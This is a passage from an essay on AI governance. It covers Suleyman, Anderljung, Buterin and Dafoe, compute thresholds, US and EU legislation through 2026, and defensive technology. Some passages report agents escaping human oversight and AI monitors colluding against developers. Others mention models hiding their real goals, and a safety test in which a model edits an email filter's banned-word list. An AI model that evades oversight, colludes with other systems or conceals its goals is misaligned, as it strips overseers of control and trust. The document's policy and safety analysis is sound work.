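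Suleyman replied that a bigger chatbot is not dangerous in itself. The danger would come from models that act on their own or improve themselves, which Inflection was not working on and which he expected to become a serious threat in about a decade. But users could already turn a chatbot into an agent. Anderljung had described AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to set itself tasks and carry them out. It worked badly and often got stuck, but it showed that a developer's decision not to build an agent does little to prevent one once other people can build on its model. Inflection did not let outsiders build on its model. Suleyman's estimate of a decade was still too long. By September 2026, campaign groups were writing to the Senate about incidents that summer involving several AI agents at once, and about models escaping human oversight, in a letter published by Americans for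 Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Suleyman also said that other companies would build large models whatever he did, and that taking part gave him influence. Events support the first claim better than the second. In March 2024 he and most of Inflection's staff moved to Microsoft, where he took charge of consumer AI. Inflection had not released a model larger than GPT-4, and its withdrawal did not visibly slow other developers. If its leaving made so little difference, its presence at White House talks may not have mattered much either. Every developer can make the same excuse, which is a good argument for a rule that binds them all.

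In 2023 Suleyman said of Inflection that "we're not trying to build a superintelligence", but in November 2025 he announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He called its goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable systems that serve people and have limited autonomy. The next month he said Microsoft would stop developing any system that might run away from it. This is close to his earlier promise to step back from autonomy and self-improvement when necessary, and in both cases he and his employer would decide when to do so.

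### Which risks persuade politicians

Suleyman advised campaigners to talk about misuse. National security officials already thought about hostile groups and threats to the state, so they understood a warning about terrorists with a capable model. Talk of superintelligence had put policymakers off. Many had heard of the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, and found it ridiculous. He told Wiblin that his advice was about tactics, and that ten times as many people should be working on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

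Three years later, politicians were talking openly about losing control of AI. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California wrote to his constituents of an "existential threat to humankind" and of developers losing control of AI agents that worked together. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Congressman Ted Lieu's office announced a bipartisan bill that would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. Suleyman's advice to avoid the subject no longer applied, but he had also said that letting people use a real system persuades them better than theory does. That observation held up well, as both Schiff and the campaign groups pointed to recent incidents.

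### From the executive order to the bills of 2026

The 10²⁶ figure entered US policy within four months of the paper. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training models above that level to report their plans, security measures and safety test results. It set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which helped address the small but dangerous systems that Huang described. The order gave the government information about these models but no power to refuse a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

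The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, went further. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need approval before release. The European Commission can have a dangerous model taken off the market. Anderljung had thought that European rules might spread, because companies prefer to train one model for the whole world. For the same reason, he wanted rules to apply to any model sold in a market, wherever its data centre was. He expected rules to spread less when a company could comply by making a cheap adjustment for European users.

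California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. It would have required safety plans, a means of shutting a model down and, later, outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public false confidence. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but required less. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

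Dean Ball worried that early rules tend to settle on the wrong targets and the wrong tools. He opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53, which is consistent because SB 53 lets companies choose their own safety methods and mostly requires them to disclose what they do. Anderljung had some sympathy with Ball's worry. He said he would put his regime in place that day if he could, but then added that waiting a year might be better, since better tests might exist by then. He was not confident about this. His remedy was to let regulators keep updating the technical standards. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a later paper he co-wrote, recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding detailed rules as knowledge improves. This approach addresses Ball's worry about tools better than his worry about targets, since the compute threshold in SB 53 is an early choice that better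 algorithms are making less useful.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has moved more slowly. By September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). One dispute was over state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House plan to override them for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a Senate draft that would have overridden them while letting Washington block unsafe models.

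Anderljung predicted in 2023 that AI companies would fight regulation until it looked inevitable and then support it, perhaps to influence the details. He took seriously the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, but thought that open procedures and waiting periods between government and industry jobs could limit it. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the main House proposal and argued that it could make dangerous releases harder to prevent. Anthropic had long presented itself as the developer most willing to accept tough rules, so the episode suggests that Anderljung relied too much on the sincerity of the companies' leaders.

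*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress in early December, none of which would override stricter state laws. Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to Anderljung's licence for releases, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

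The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, contains several of Anderljung's other ideas. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, as bank supervisors do, and would test models before the companies used them internally. Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow, which resembles his cap on the size of each new model. The bill would also hold developers liable when a model's unintended actions harm other people. Anderljung had wanted liability to supplement licences, since courts are harder to capture than a single regulator. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed, which would have been June 2028 even if Congress had passed it that month.

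## Whether technology can be steered: Vitalik Buterin and Allan Dafoe

Licensing would let a government decide who may build the strongest AI, and Buterin worries about what a bad government would do with that power. He would rather change which technologies people build. If defences against viruses, hackers and lies were cheap and common, he argues, societies would have less need for a powerful protector. Dafoe's research suggests this is difficult because rival states and companies tend to adopt whatever gives them an advantage, even if most people would have preferred something else.

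### What Buterin accepts from each side

In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for faster technological progress. Buterin answered a month later with an essay that Fortune (2023) estimated at 10,000 words. Andreessen shared it approvingly, and so did a social media account about the dangers of AI.

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. On his chart of life expectancy, the world wars are dips in a century of enormous gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. But he thought people had to choose the direction technology takes. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because worry about climate change attracted engineers and money.

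Those repairs came after years of visible damage. Buterin agreed with the other camp that a superintelligent AI might leave nobody alive to make repairs. In early 2024 he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8% or 9%, down from 10%, partly because the previous year's progress had seemed slow to him, though later progress has weakened that reason.

Buterin's distrust of central authority comes partly from Russia, where he was born. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities sometimes let a protest go ahead, identify the participants by facial recognition and knock on their doors weeks later. AI might remove the limit that kept old empires from watching everyone. Buterin noted that OpenAI served over 100 million customers with 500 employees, and feared that a political elite of the same size could control a country, using robot soldiers that would not refuse its orders. Wiblin, who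 grew up in Australia, found it easier to trust governments. Buterin responded with a thought experiment in which control of AI is handed to a major government picked at random.

Spreading AI among many owners might prevent this, but Buterin doubted that the balance would last. If every system improves at the same exponential rate, a 10% lead stays at 10%. If progress feeds on itself more strongly, the lead grows. For example, if each system's rate of improvement is proportional to the square of its ability, a system that starts 10% ahead will be 83% ahead when its rival has improved fivefold, and 11 times as capable when the rival has improved tenfold.

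Buterin bases his proposal, defensive acceleration or d/acc, on a theory that geography affects how people are governed. Switzerland's mountains protected it from its neighbours and helped it keep a liberal, decentralised government. On the open Mongolian steppe, people had to conquer or be conquered, and harsh rulers did well. Buterin wants inventors to make the rest of the world more like Switzerland by developing technology that makes defence easier.

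### Clean air and Community Notes

Buterin asked Wiblin to imagine a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each case to 18 others. Today it would reach every major city before anyone responded. In the better-prepared world he described, scientists spot it early by testing sewage, and volunteers search social media for reports of illness. Filters or ultraviolet lamps clear the virus from indoor air in about a minute instead of an hour, which he thought might cut the number of people each case infects from 18 to nine or fewer. Within days, laboratories sequence the virus and make a vaccine that people can spray up their own noses.

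An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects fewer than one other person. If each case still infected nine others with the air filters running, vaccines and masks would have to prevent about 89% of the remaining infections, compared with 94% without the filters. Clean air would slow this virus but could not stop it alone. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, described a milder outbreak in 2042, which ends after 60% of people stay home when ill and wear masks when a pocket air tester detects the virus. If those people infected nobody, the spread would fall by 60%, which would be enough only if each case had been infecting fewer than 2.5 others.

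None of this requires an authoritarian government. Buterin thought it would take at most $5 billion of public money, which governments had not spent. His own contribution came from a large gift of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that he received in 2021. He gave many of the tokens to an Indian COVID relief fund, expecting them to raise no more than $25 million. They raised $470 million, and part of that went to Balvi, a programme that funds open-source work on airborne disease. Such windfalls are a poor way to fund protection against pandemics. Owocki (2026), a supporter of d/acc, wrote in *The d/acc Ecosystem* that it still needed capital and people to vet its projects.

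Buterin's favourite defence against misinformation is Community Notes, the system that lets users of X attach corrections to other people's posts. A simple vote would let the larger political camp win. Instead, an algorithm estimates two numbers for each user and two for each note, choosing the values that best reproduce all the votes:

predicted vote = user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

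If 80 voters lean right (polarity +1) and 20 lean left (polarity −1), a partisan right-wing note might get 80 votes for and 20 against. Polarity completely explains that pattern, so the note earns no credit for helpfulness and X does not display it. A note that both camps like gets a high helpfulness score because polarity cannot explain its support.

Buterin looked through the highest-scoring notes and thought the method worked. One pointed out that a picture of a drone show over Mexico City was AI-generated. Another corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had given a monthly figure for COVID deaths as a daily one. But opponents take time to agree, and during the war in Gaza some notes appeared a day after the false posts, when readers had already made up their minds. Some people also complained that Russia's supporters were using large numbers of accounts to get notes removed.

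Buterin wants designers to prove a limit on the damage fake accounts can do. He designed a scheme for funding public projects in which an attacker with *k* accounts can take at most *c* × *k*² of the money, where *c* is a constant. Doubling the accounts quadruples the maximum loss, but the organisers know the limit. Community Notes had no such guarantee, and AI makes convincing fake accounts cheaper to create.

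### Liability and an emergency limit on chips

The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that AI will speed up research in every field at once, and that a decisive advantage for attackers in just one field could be enough to destroy civilisation. Buterin replied to 80,000 Hours that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannons defeated castles, yet it is unclear whether warfare as a whole now favours attackers more than it did 1,000 years ago. This answers the claim that a single weakness must be fatal, but Buterin didn't explain what would make up for an engineered virus, and Wiblin didn't press him. Buterin conceded that the transition could be dangerous and that some kinds of AI might have to slow down.

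He was also vague about which rules he wanted. He suggested exempting any model that runs on ordinary consumer hardware, because people value open models for privacy and control, which they get only from models small enough to run themselves. He wanted safety rules to stay narrow so that nobody could use them to impose unrelated political views.

By January 2025 Buterin had a more definite answer. He thought the best objection to his first essay was that superintelligence might arrive within about six years, too soon for most of his defences. He therefore proposed legal liability for harm that AI causes. Users would pay first, since they decide what to do with a model, but few could afford to pay for a catastrophe, so developers and companies that offer AI services would share the liability. He also considered making computer owners liable if an AI hacked their machines and used them to do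 serious harm, which would give many organisations a reason to improve their security.

Buterin thought armed forces were the most likely source of a catastrophe, but liability would do little to restrain them because they rarely have to answer to a court. If liability proved too weak, he would prepare a way to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

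Dafoe cited an estimate that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, they would make up for a 90% cut in compute in about 2.1 years and a 99% cut in about 4.2. It would probably take longer, because researchers need compute to improve algorithms. The plan could therefore achieve the delay Buterin wanted, but it relies on the kind of on-chip control that Heim thought a rival might break. It would also let any one of the three bodies shut down the world's AI industry, which is an odd power for Buterin to create. He called both liability and the chip limit temporary, because a laptop can do what a supercomputer did roughly five years earlier.

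### Dafoe on competition and the opening of Japan

Dafoe wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism when the idea was out of favour. Most scholars of technology studied how particular people had designed particular machines, and found arguments and choices everywhere. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that studying technology this closely can miss long trends. He compared it to studying ripples in a pond and dismissing someone who notices that the tide follows the Moon.

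Dafoe explained the trends by competition. When critics of determinism say that technology merely opens a door, he replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group uses a technology to become richer or stronger, its rivals have to copy it or lose resources to that group. They may copy it long before anyone attacks, because their leaders can foresee the threat. This makes the theory hard to test, since a country that copies a neighbour without being attacked may also be acting out of admiration. Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had clearly chosen a different path.

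Dafoe's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, kept a feudal order with the samurai at the top and wanted little to do with foreigners. He says the government gathered the country's gunsmiths and paid them not to make guns until people in Japan had forgotten how. This is an exaggeration, because Japanese lords kept matchlock guns throughout the period, but the country did fall far behind Europe in weapons.

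In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could travel against the wind. He demonstrated his cannon and gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He said he would return in a year, with more ships, to complete negotiations. Japan opened to trade, and its factions spent about 15 years fighting over how to respond. The winners restored the emperor and sent people abroad to learn Western industry. By the Second World War, Japan could challenge the US and Britain for control of Asia.

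Wiblin pointed out that a country on the steppe would never have had two centuries to fall behind. The sea gave Japan's rulers the independence that Buterin expects from good defences, but they used it to preserve a rigid hierarchy. Safety from foreigners did not make ordinary Japanese people free, and it ended when foreigners built better ships.

Some critics apply the older argument to AI, saying that calling AGI inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else. Dafoe replied that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what they can change, so they can put their effort where it will last. This is sensible advice if someone can tell which efforts are hopeless, but Dafoe was by then working for a company trying to build AGI. Rivals do sometimes hold back. Buterin's examples include the ozone treaty and the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons, although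 he doubted that such restraint could work forever.

Dafoe was also cautious about developing safer technologies first. Someone could have invented the seat belt before the car, but most cases are harder because a person has to find two workable paths, predict where each will lead and choose one that the market would have neglected. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Companies needed something similar to make chatbots useful, so Dafoe thought the researchers might have brought it forward by only a couple of years. He still favoured safety research, especially on problems that companies have little reason to solve before it is too late, such as models that hide their real goals.

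### Cooperative AI and Google DeepMind's framework

Dafoe proposed developing cooperative AI early, meaning systems that are good at finding and keeping agreements. He argued that this could matter as much as alignment. If alignment worked only within certain limits, governments that cooperated well could agree to stay within them. If alignment worked perfectly but governments did not cooperate, each would have an obedient AI to use against the others. The first case assumes that people know where the limits are, but a deceptive model could conceal them.

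AI might make agreements easier by removing the need to bluff. Suppose a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $80. Each hides the true figure to get a better price, so they may fail to agree. Dafoe imagined putting two AI negotiators in a sealed box that reveals only the final deal, or that there is none. The negotiators could speak frankly because nothing else they said would leave the box. Each would still work for its own client, because Dafoe was interested in skill at cooperation rather than niceness.

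Skill at cooperating could also help criminals work together. Agreements can harm those who have no part in them. Farm animals have suffered as humans got better at cooperating, and people could end up in a similar position if AI systems dealt mainly with one another. Dafoe thought the biggest danger might be collusion. Many safety plans use one AI to watch another, which fails if the two cooperate against their developers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have argued for the opposite order of development, in which AI excels at science while remaining socially naive. Dafoe thought his approach was better on balance but wanted researchers to investigate the risks first.

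At Google DeepMind, Dafoe directed the team behind the company's Frontier Safety Framework, then a six-page plan to test models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards when those abilities crossed a threshold. One test checked whether a model would notice that a filter was deleting certain words from its email, find the list of banned words and edit it. Gemini 1.0 did badly on such tests, scoring at most two out of five for cyberattacks and three for persuasion. Dafoe expected that cyber skills might improve significantly within six to 18 months.

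Wiblin objected that a company should not judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell. Dafoe said governments and outside testers should eventually play a part, and that the framework was Google's first guess at what future rules might look like. He denied that it was "cheap talk", but he was speaking for his employer, and the framework left Google free to change its mind. His own research points to another weakness, which is that testing a model reveals little about what rival governments will do with it. Similarly, inspecting a train before the First World War would not have revealed that railways gave an advantage to whichever army mobilised first and made mobilisation hard to reverse.

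### When a preference for defence can last

If competition determines which technologies succeed, defensive ones should do best when they benefit whoever pays for them, as secure software usually does. Buterin predicted that AI would eventually find every bug and that developers would run it before releasing their code, leaving attackers nothing to exploit.

Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours some early evidence for the first part of this prediction. In Project Naptime, a Google security team gave language models software tools and room to reason, which made them much better at cybersecurity tasks. Attackers can use the same skill, but Dafoe noted that people in computer security usually encourage the search for flaws, because software makers can then issue patches. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and many owners are slow to do so.

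Buterin may still be right about new code, but old systems will remain vulnerable for years. Like Heim, Dafoe hoped responsible developers would use the best models to defend everyone against weaker ones. He thought a two-year lead might be enough, but open models are now only months behind.

Clean air is a different problem because the owner of a building pays for the filters, while much of the benefit goes to people who would have caught the disease later. Filters are cheap, so a country that installs them does not fall behind its competitors, but competition gives it little reason to start. A preference for defensive technology could last in this case if governments paid for the filters.

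Steering technology is least likely to last when it means giving up power. Buterin hopes that people will keep control of the future by eventually merging with AI through brain implants. Wiblin compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would only slow the aeroplane down. Buterin replied that the comparison fits intelligence less well, because AI already learns from human writing, but he admitted that competition might eventually remove the human part.

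A company that paused its AI work would also give up power. If it stopped alone for the one or two years Buterin had in mind, its rivals could overtake it. His chip limit would stop everyone at once, but governments would have to agree to build it into the hardware years earlier, while they were still competing to own the most chips.
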